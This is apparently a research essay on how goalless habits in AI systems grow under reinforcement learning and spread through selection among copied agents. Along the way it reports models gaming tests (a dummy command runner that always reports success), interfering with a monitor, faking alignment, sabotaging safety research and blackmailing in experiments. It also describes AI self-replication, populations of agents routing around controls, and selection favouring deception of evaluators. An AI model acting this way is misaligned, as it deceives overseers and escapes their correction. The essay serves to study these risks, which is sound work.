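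Patterns from three families can do equally well in this graph. *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence itself or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at something that comes after influence. For example, a schemer that aims to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to score well in training, because it can't make many if the developers never deploy it. The third family combines motivations that are each active only in certain contexts but together earn as much reward as the other two families. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experimental model that cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation.

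Rote habits can belong to such a mixture because a pattern that is active in only one kind of situation needs to be rewarded only there. If running every test twice always raises the score on a certain kind of task, a fixed habit of doing so is rewarded as much as a plan to maximize the score. Mallen and Shlegeris define "motivation" broadly enough to include such habits, and one of their examples is the motivation that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. They acknowledge that their definition can fit any behavior, much as Shah's utility function can, so calling something a motivation in their sense does not show that it would pass the obstacle test.

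The families come apart when the usual behavior stops paying:

| Pattern | What it does when the usual action no longer earns reward |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Switches to whatever it expects to earn reward now |
| Schemer | Switches if that helps it reach its long-term goal |
| Rote habit | Continues until further training weakens it |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a test that could expose a reward-seeker. Developers honestly offer the system control of its own training in an isolated environment and check whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that pursues only its current reward should accept, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. A fitness-seeker that aims to influence deployment should decline. A rote habit gives a system no reason to accept or decline, so the test could miss the habit even if the system isn't hiding it.

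### How fast a rewarded habit grows

A choice between two actions is enough to show how a habit grows. At some point in its work, a model either performs a habit, with probability p, or does something else. The habit earns Δr more reward on average than the alternative. The model controls p through a single parameter θ, the log-odds of the habit:

θ = ln[p / (1 − p)].

If the alternative earns r, the average reward is J = r + pΔr. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so

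dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)Δr.

*Policy gradient* methods adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises average reward. *Natural* policy gradient first divides this slope by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in θ affects the probabilities of the actions. For a choice between two actions, the Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so the two cancel. With a learning rate of 1, this gives

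dθ/dt = Δr, and therefore dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δr.

The log-odds rise at a constant rate, but the habit's frequency grows slowly at first. A habit that appears 1% of the time has log-odds of about −4.6. If Δr is 0.1 per step, the habit appears only 9% of the time after 23 steps. The log-odds reach zero after about 46 steps, when the habit appears half the time, and after about 92 steps it appears 99% of the time. The derivation doesn't assume that the model represents an outcome, since the grader alone determines Δr.

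The number of steps depends on the training algorithm. Without the division by Fisher information, the equation becomes dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²Δr, and the same habit takes about 1,080 steps to reach 50%, though it still grows whenever Δr is positive. Real language models use the same parameters for many behaviors, so strengthening one habit can change others, which a one-parameter model can't capture.

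A habit that never occurs cannot grow under either equation, because p = 0 makes the rate zero. Even a rare habit may give training nothing to reinforce. If a model shows a habit in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts at a task, there is a 92% chance that none of them includes it. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning certain ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

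The payoff can also come long after the action. In basic policy gradient methods, as Redwood Research explains, training reinforces an action at time t in proportion to its *return*, the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + ...

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, if an agent requests access at the first step and receives a reward of 1 four steps later, the return for the request is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of a task, which can reinforce every step that led to it. Training can therefore strengthen a habit because of consequences that the model never predicts.

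The coding agent that collects permissions shows how such a habit can become broader than necessary. Suppose half of its tasks need a special permission, and asking for it raises the average score on those tasks by 0.22. On the other half, asking wastes a little time and lowers the score by 0.02. An agent that always asks then scores an average of 0.10 more per task than one that never does, so the habit goes from 1% to 50% in 46 steps. An agent that asked only when necessary would score higher still, but by just 0.01 per task. If selective asking started out 1/99 as common as indiscriminate asking, it would take about 460 steps to become equally common. If unnecessary requests didn't lower the score, training would never favor the selective policy over the indiscriminate one.

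### Whether general motives replace habits

A collection of habits is seriously limited because it includes none suited to an unfamiliar kind of task. The model may still be able to predict which actions would score well on such a task, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever leads it to use those predictions, such as a general desire for reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn from text. A model learns something specific to each passage and something about language in general, and training strengthens the general lessons more overall because they apply to so many other passages.

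A general motive also adapts faster than a habit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that developers could redirect a fitness-seeker with a small amount of training, or perhaps just by describing the new scoring rules, if it had learned to trust such descriptions. Training has to weaken a habit step by step. If new rules penalized a habit that appears 99% of the time by 0.1 per step, natural policy gradient would take another 46 steps to bring it back down to 50%, and the model would lose reward throughout.

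Steinhardt's point about drives without limits also counts against durable tilts, since training should reduce a habit that interferes with every task and so lowers scores. Developers also test models before release and may retrain them if they dislike what they find, which is a further kind of selection. A tilt doesn't lead a model to hide anything from these tests.

These arguments depend on how varied training is and how much computation habits require. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that training will involve few enough kinds of incentive for a mixture of habits to earn nearly all the available reward. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, for example, one motivation for each may be enough. Habits are also quicker than working out from scratch how to maximize reward, and often more reliable. Limits on a model's computation therefore favor habits, but a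 general motive is simpler because it can cover every context.

Training is slow to remove a habit that lowers reward only slightly. With natural policy gradient, a habit that lowers reward by 0.001 per step takes about 4,600 steps to fall from 99% to 50%, and one that doesn't lower reward has no tendency to fall. Training also doesn't discourage a habit for harm that the reward leaves out. For example, an agent's unused permissions may make a break-in worse years later, but that doesn't affect the agent's scores unless someone includes the risk in the reward.

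Training may also be *path-dependent*, meaning its result depends heavily on the order of events. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, a model tries a certain cheat early in training, gets caught several times and stops trying, so it never discovers a subtler version that would earn more reward. The same process could preserve a harmless-looking habit if the model never tries the alternative that would replace it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave could end up with different values even after identical fine-tuning. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that strong path dependence would make their own causal model much less useful, because a single causal graph leaves out the order in which patterns formed.

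Training could also, by chance, produce policies that seek influence for its own sake, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2019. Developers search among a great many possible policies and keep those that perform well. Influence-seeking policies would perform well in training because looking useful is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen, but he was concerned partly because far more goals could lead a system to seek influence than to do just what its developers wanted. Such policies might also learn to get around attempts to remove them.

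Only part of this argument carries over to tilts. A habit that appears often enough for training to reinforce it can gain influence without having that as a goal, as the two-action equation shows. But a habit will not find a way around a measure that suppresses it. Redwood Research suspects that rote patterns are less dangerous than fitness-seeking for related reasons: they involve no ambition, and they depend more on the system being in its usual circumstances.

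It can be hard to tell in practice whether an AI's poor work serves a goal. Redwood Research worries that fitness-seekers will do research that looks good wherever someone might check it and is poor elsewhere. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a system could produce the same poor work merely because it never learned useful habits for tasks that are hard to check. Either system would mislead people who relied on its research, but only the fitness-seeker would adjust its work to what it expected them to check.

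### When narrow training has broad effects

The equations do not determine whether a habit learned on one kind of task will appear on others. Jan Betley and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that it can in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing security weaknesses. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a survey had failed to predict it.

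Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked them 44 questions, few of them related to the training. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

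All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong ones produced slightly more than the obvious ones. The correct answers did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power was not enough by itself. They also used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, which also produced broad misalignment. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they suspect the training draws on something the model has already learned.

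The size of the effect varies with the model, the data and the question. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, so some of the variation seems to come from what the model was already like.

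To find an explanation, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened each of these and kept the ten that had the greatest effect on misalignment. The strongest of the ten corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. References to a "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some versions of o3-mini.

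A likely explanation is that pretraining gives a model patterns for imitating many kinds of character, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

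It is still odd that a model can become generally malicious when training rewards it only for bad advice about cars. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. A reader's comment on an earlier version, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, suggests this is because a model has to connect its behavior to the subject of the question to give bad advice only about cars, but not to change its character.

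Emergent misalignment is probably the clearest experimental example of a broad harmful tilt that needs no goal. Advice to rob a bank and advice to skip a medical checkup do not obviously serve the same outcome, though the 44 questions did not put obstacles in the models' way, so the answers can't rule out a goal. In at least one case the tilt was not very stable. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment completely with 200 harmless examples. A developer who knows about such a tilt may be able to correct it with little extra training, but one who tests only the model's advice about cars will not discover how far it extends.

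### When learned cheating stays narrow

Experiments with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, have given less consistent results. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about such hacks and then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat. It also pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases on another. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. These models cheated consistently but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs.

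In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied programming tasks that the models could cheat on. They gave the models no preliminary lessons and let them discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In some tasks it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success, so every test appeared to pass.

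Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game in which they could tamper with the opponent. But they showed almost no other misalignment, scoring about zero on six behavioral tests from Anthropic's experiment, which included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The only exception was Kimi, which sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to cause broader misalignment by telling a model during training that cheating was terrible and evil. It soon went back to cheating and showed no other change of character.

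Both models developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on written examples, so they were not simply resistant to it. The difference may lie in the preliminary lessons. Documents that describe reward hacking as a single kind of misconduct could lead a model to associate it with a malicious character, whereas a model that discovers cheats one by one may learn only those cheats.

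The results also bear on whether general motives replace habits. The two models did well on tasks similar to their training but often missed obvious opportunities to cheat elsewhere, whereas a general desire for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever they could cheat. In new environments they tended to stop after trying the first exploit they thought of, though in training they would work through several. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of strategies and a slight drive to use them. This looks more like a mixture of motivations tied to particular contexts than like a reward-seeker. The training may partly explain this, since it consisted almost entirely of software tasks and may have been too short for a more general motive to form.

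### How far training in good behavior carries over

Developers who want to correct a tilt need their training to carry over to new situations too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving Anthropic's models a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in very similar situations, the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

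Training this close to the test did not improve the results of separate audits, but training on another set of examples did. In these, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice matched the best results of the earlier approach with one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behavior, the rate was 19%.

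General documents could help too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about those principles and stories about admirable AIs, most of them unrelated to the tests, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. So a disposition that training has made broad can also be fairly stable, at least when later training doesn't work against it.

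In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to look for. Developers may not know this when a tilt is new.

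Developers have had less encouraging results than these experiments. In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Some results in *Teaching Claude Why* fit this description. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

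## Selection among competing AI systems

Training changes one model at a time, but a tilt can also become more common when people choose among AI systems and copy the ones that have it. Several researchers have compared this process to natural selection, and they disagree about how much danger it creates.

### Variation, heredity and unequal copying

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes or living things. The members of a population must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals (heredity), and some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ (differential propagation).

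Suppose many companies use the same coding agent, and each gives it a different *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model reads before every task. A company that needs a new prompt usually starts from one that worked for another company, so successful prompts get copied more. All three conditions hold, even though the underlying model never changes and no agent tries to get itself copied.

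Lewontin's conditions determine whether selection can act, but not how far it moves a trait. Biologists calculate that with an equation that George Price developed in the early 1970s. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as a first step toward a theory of AI evolution. Let z be a variant's tilt, such as the share of jobs on which an agent asks for permissions it doesn't need. Let w be the number of copies the variant leaves, and let d be the average difference in tilt between those copies and the original. With bars for averages over the population, the average tilt changes by

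Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + mean(w × d) / w̄.

The first part, the selection term, is positive when variants with more of the tilt leave more copies. The second, the transmission term, covers changes during copying, whether or not they help a variant spread.

Take two equally common prompts. Agents with the first ask for unneeded permissions on 0.1 of their jobs, and agents with the second on 0.3, so the average is 0.2. The first prompt leaves 1 copy and the second 1.2, perhaps because agents that already have every permission finish more jobs. Whoever adapts a prompt also tends to add a line about getting the job done, which raises the tilt of each copy by 0.02. Then w̄ is 1.1, the covariance is 0.01, and

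Δz̄ = 0.01 / 1.1 + 0.022 / 1.1 ≈ 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029.

More than two thirds of the rise in the average, from 0.2 to 0.229, came from the editing rather than from competition.

Selection only changes how common existing variants are, so by itself it can't raise the average above 0.3 in this example. It stops once the first prompt has disappeared, unless copying supplies new variants. Editing can raise the average past 0.3 if it keeps adding to the tilt.

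As with a rewarded habit in training, the log-odds of the second prompt rise at a constant rate, here ln 1.2 (about 0.18) per round of copying. If it started at 1% of the population, it would reach half after about 25 rounds.

When people copy prompts carelessly, a tilt can die out even if its prompt leaves more copies than a rival's. Suppose one prompt leaves 2 copies, but rewording destroys its tilt in 60% of them, so an average of only 0.8 copies still have it. Another prompt leaves just 1.2 copies, but its tilt survives rewording 95% of the time, so an average of 1.14 copies keep it. The first tilt dies out and the second spreads. Harris describes the biological version of this effect, "survival of the flattest", which experiments with viruses have confirmed. Where people edit prompts freely, competition may therefore favor tilts that are hard to edit out.

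### Breeding and running wild

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that this will harm people. Boudry and Friederich summarize his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticizing it. Hendrycks expects that there will be many AI systems, that some will do better than others, and that developers will keep and copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, because organisms that protect themselves and gather resources tend to leave more offspring. Altruism evolves under narrower conditions, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favor, and Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between people and far more capable machines. He argues that companies and governments will have to adopt the most effective agents to keep up with their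 rivals, and he expects such agents to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

Unlike instrumental convergence, Hendrycks's argument doesn't start from a goal. If selfish behavior leads to more copies of the systems that show it, the behavior will spread whether or not any system has the goal of spreading it. The argument could therefore apply to tilts that serve no goal.

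The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but for many breeds, people have killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, which has made those breeds meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They argue that Hendrycks establishes selection in Lewontin's minimal sense and then draws a conclusion that holds only for *blind* selection, in which nobody decides which variants reproduce. AI systems are still domesticated. People decided what to build, test and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild.

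They also do not think that market competition amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete hard, but passengers and regulators want safe flights, so competition has helped make flying safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich qualify their argument by noting that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI systems. They also say that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AI systems went "feral", meaning that they escaped human control and reproduced by themselves.

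Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, joined the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS. The paper distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. This is close to the line between domestication and going feral, but they find the comparison with farm animals less comforting. The announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect it.

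They also doubt that a single breeder controls selection. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, and a platform that uses its model may then select for holding users' attention or getting past filters.

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary that July. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but called their assessment of how close it is "overstated" (quoted in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry 2026, *Reply to Boudry*). In a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that developers have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks that a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Having many breeders doesn't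 make selection blind, he argues, since thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and breeds without a central plan. If a platform selects AI systems that hook their users, he blames the people who profit, as with cigarettes.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues defend the claim that even breeding can go wrong. Breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them by their behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. If an agent does serious harm on one job in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 jobs has a 90% chance of finding no such harm. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and in one experiment broke into other computers to do it. They acknowledge that this behavior did not evolve, but it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

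The two sides mostly agree on what would be dangerous and disagree about how near it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to judge this for each deployment by checking whether it can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, whether these change, whether some versions do better than others, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. The companies that share prompts for their coding agents would meet the middle three criteria even if a person made every copy, and those three are enough for a tilt to spread.

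### Traits that breeders get without choosing them

This dispute is mostly about selfishness and a drive for dominance. Boudry makes a fair case that breeders who dislike these traits can select against them. His case is weaker for tilts, because a breeder may not notice a tilt or may have no reason to mind it.

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. They also mention that potato breeders have often ended up with poisonous varieties because they selected plants without understanding the genes involved. They answer that selection by people who don't understand what they are breeding is still not blind in the way that favors selfishness. That may be so, but a potato can be poisonous without being selfish, because a harmful trait can come along with the traits the breeder wanted.

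Biologists use the term *correlated traits* for traits that change together under selection because they share an underlying cause. The Price equation already covers them, since its selection term depends only on whether variants with more of a trait leave more copies. In the two-prompt example, companies don't need to know how many permissions their agents request. If they copy the prompts whose agents finish the most jobs, and those agents also request more permissions, selection still raises the average by 0.009.

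Correlations between traits can also benefit people. If agents that explain their steps clearly also make fewer mistakes, customers who prefer clear explanations will get more reliable agents without testing for reliability. A breeder who finds a harmful correlation can also start selecting on both traits, for example by penalizing agents for unneeded permissions. Domestication therefore helps protect people against tilts that annoy them, such as adding many warnings to every answer. It provides little protection against tilts that harm someone other than the buyer or whose harm appears only years later, and it may promote tilts that users enjoy, such as flattery.

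### A market in which nobody plans

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on language-model agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had a population of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers did ten runs in each of three conditions.

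In two of the conditions, agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One condition fined them 500 for each error, while the other had no fine for errors but charged 1 unit for every token an agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

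No agent could plan to survive, because nobody told the agents about the fines, the charges or the possibility of bankruptcy. They also received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the rules either.

These rules put most of the early agents under heavy pressure. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy, but the initial average was 37%. At that accuracy, an agent loses 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. In the market with token charges, an agent must write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, and the first agents wrote about 309.

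| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The two markets started out almost the same but diverged. Prompts in the market where errors were expensive came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market where tokens were expensive came to include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

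The collapse in accuracy is the most interesting result because the market with token charges paid the same for right and wrong answers, so it did not directly favor errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does long multiplication by writing out the steps, at least with its extended thinking switched off as it was here, so an agent that writes less makes more mistakes. Selection for short answers therefore also lowered accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

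The neutral condition was meant to separate selection from the effects of rewriting. Agents in it earned and paid nothing. Each round, the program removed two of them at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The population still had variation and heredity, but no prompt had a systematic advantage. The selection term of the Price equation should therefore average zero, and any consistent trend would have to come from transmission. Accuracy in this condition rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them.

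This control suggests that rewriting, rather than competition, may account for a good part of the rise from 37% to 94%. Subtracting the neutral condition's rise from the market's would not isolate the effect of competition, because neutral prompts went through more rewriting. The neutral condition replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy in that market to selection, but not its higher token use, which did not differ significantly from the neutral condition. In the market with token charges, they attribute both declines to selection, which apparently outweighed an opposite effect from rewriting.

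The habit of answering without working through the problem is a tilt in each agent, not a goal. An agent whose prompt doesn't mention that tokens cost money would not look for another way to save them. The habit also reinforced itself, because its effect on profits led to more agents with the same habit. Every task was arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit extends to other kinds of task.

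The experiment was deliberately simple. It used one model, and the agents didn't trade, communicate or set prices. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. They chose a correlation they already knew about, so the experiment can't show how often unexpected ones arise. A market that charged for both tokens and errors might have kept accuracy up, but they didn't test one.

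Most real customers don't keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they have to check the answers to find out. Companies pay for tokens, and they don't always check work such as an agent's summary of a long report. Selection for cheap answers could lower the quality of that work for quite a while before anyone complained.

### How a population gets around an obstacle

A single system with a tilt doesn't look for ways past a safeguard, but a population of such systems under selection can find them.

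Suppose many thousands of purchasing assistants have the same tilt toward Norwood but slightly different prompts, and Norwood pays the firms that run them a commission on each order. When customers remove Norwood from their supplier lists, nearly all the assistants order elsewhere and stop earning commission. But one prompt in 1,000 happens to name a reseller of Norwood's goods as a good source of office supplies. Assistants with that prompt keep earning, so in each round of copying the firms make twice as many copies of each of them as of each other assistant. After ten rounds, about half of all assistants order Norwood's goods through the reseller.

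None of these assistants looked for the reseller. Each one orders from whichever source its prompt favors and would give up if someone blocked that source. The population still passes the obstacle test, because orders keep reaching Norwood by another route. If the customers block the reseller too, the firms will make more copies of any prompt that happens to favor a third route. Selection can thus carry a trait around obstacles even if no assistant with that trait searches for a way around them. Training can do the same, but a developer can stop a training process, while the firms in this example may not even know that they are running a search.

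Antibiotic resistance in bacteria is the best-known real case. An antibiotic kills the bacteria that lack resistance and leaves room for those that have it, so resistance spreads without any bacterium trying to defeat the drug. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect any imperfect control on evolving AI to have the same effect, because it gives the greatest advantage to variants that evade it.

This effect is larger when the control is stronger. If one copy in 1,000 can evade a control without being copied less, and the control reduces the copying of all the others by 10%, the evaders need about 66 rounds to make up half the population. If it reduces their copying by 90%, the evaders need only three. A strong control may still be the better choice because it leaves far fewer copies that could vary, so an evading variant may never arise. If a control stops all copying, selection cannot occur.

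Selection is also a clumsier way to search than planning. It can't prepare for obstacles that haven't appeared yet, and it finds only routes that some variant already happens to take. Most variants fail, often where people can see them, and defenders can adapt too. Boudry compares feral AI to computer viruses, some of which change their own code to avoid detection. Virus makers and antivirus companies have competed for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

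Pilgrim and colleagues did not put an obstacle in their agents' way, so their experiment doesn't show this kind of search directly. An easy one to add would be for the program to delete every instruction to be silent or brief from the prompts it copied. Token use would at first go back up. If it later fell because of some other wording, the population would have got around the deletion.

Selection might also turn a tilt into a goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) begins its explanation of why animals pursue goals with the danger of leaving everything to natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that would have killed it. Its sense of taste is a *vicarious selector*, an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before selection can eliminate the animal. Heylighen argues that language models have no such drives, because they did not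 evolve to maintain themselves and they take their goals from users' prompts.

That last point is less reassuring when the prompts themselves are under selection. A purchasing assistant whose prompt includes the sentence "If Norwood is unavailable, find another way to buy its products" would search for another way itself, and it would keep earning commission while other assistants depended on a chance rewording of their prompts. Language models can already pursue goals when instructed to, so a single edit to a prompt might turn a tilt into a goal, even if Boudry is right that blind selection needs thousands of generations to produce a drive from nothing.

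### What lasts over many generations

The Price equation describes one round of copying at a time. Harris's theory covers the long run, in a future where AI systems design their own successors. In this model, people control each program's *fitness*, meaning how much computing power its successors receive, but not what successors it designs. Successors may have little in common with the program that designed them, so Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree rather than as small, reversible mutations.

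A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, which Harris measures by a *lineage exponent*, roughly the line's average growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After three generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and B's by 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. B's lead keeps growing, so a developer who chose A because it was fitter than B at the start would have chosen the less successful line.

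Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a line of programs could keep designing worse successors forever. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value any design can reach if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only reproduces itself exactly. The locked copies preserve each improvement while other branches try new designs.

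Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one from a program's real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If programs inherit the two parts independently and fitness is their sum, fitness can reach its maximum only when both parts do. Selection therefore favors programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible. The proof does not require the second part to be deception or any program to intend to deceive, so the same result holds for any tilt that gets a program copied more than its capability alone would.

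Harris tentatively recommends allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, so that programs would no longer gain an advantage by fooling people. He accepts that programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. Such flaws can be serious, since selection on token count ruined accuracy in the simulated market even though the count is objective. Harris's model also leaves out communication between systems, and its programs don't adjust their designs in response to people or to one another.

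Selection can also favor tilts that benefit people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when this happens. An *aligned* AI instance spends some of its resources on helping humans, while a *self-directed* one spends everything on copying itself. Each lineage has a heritable probability of aligned behavior, and no system needs to reason about human welfare. Alignment may at first seem bound to die out, because helping humans leaves fewer resources for copying and every AI lineage benefits from a thriving human population, including those that did nothing to help it.

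It can survive as a kind of insurance. Instances in one lineage share software and hardware, so a single failure can disable many of them at once, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this works. In ordinary generations, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and an aligned one 1.5. In one generation out of ten, a failure disables the whole lineage, and people restore only the aligned instances, one copy each. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

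0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(f).

This is highest at f = 0.4. A lineage with no aligned instances grows faster until the first failure wipes it out, while a fully aligned one gives up too much growth in ordinary times.

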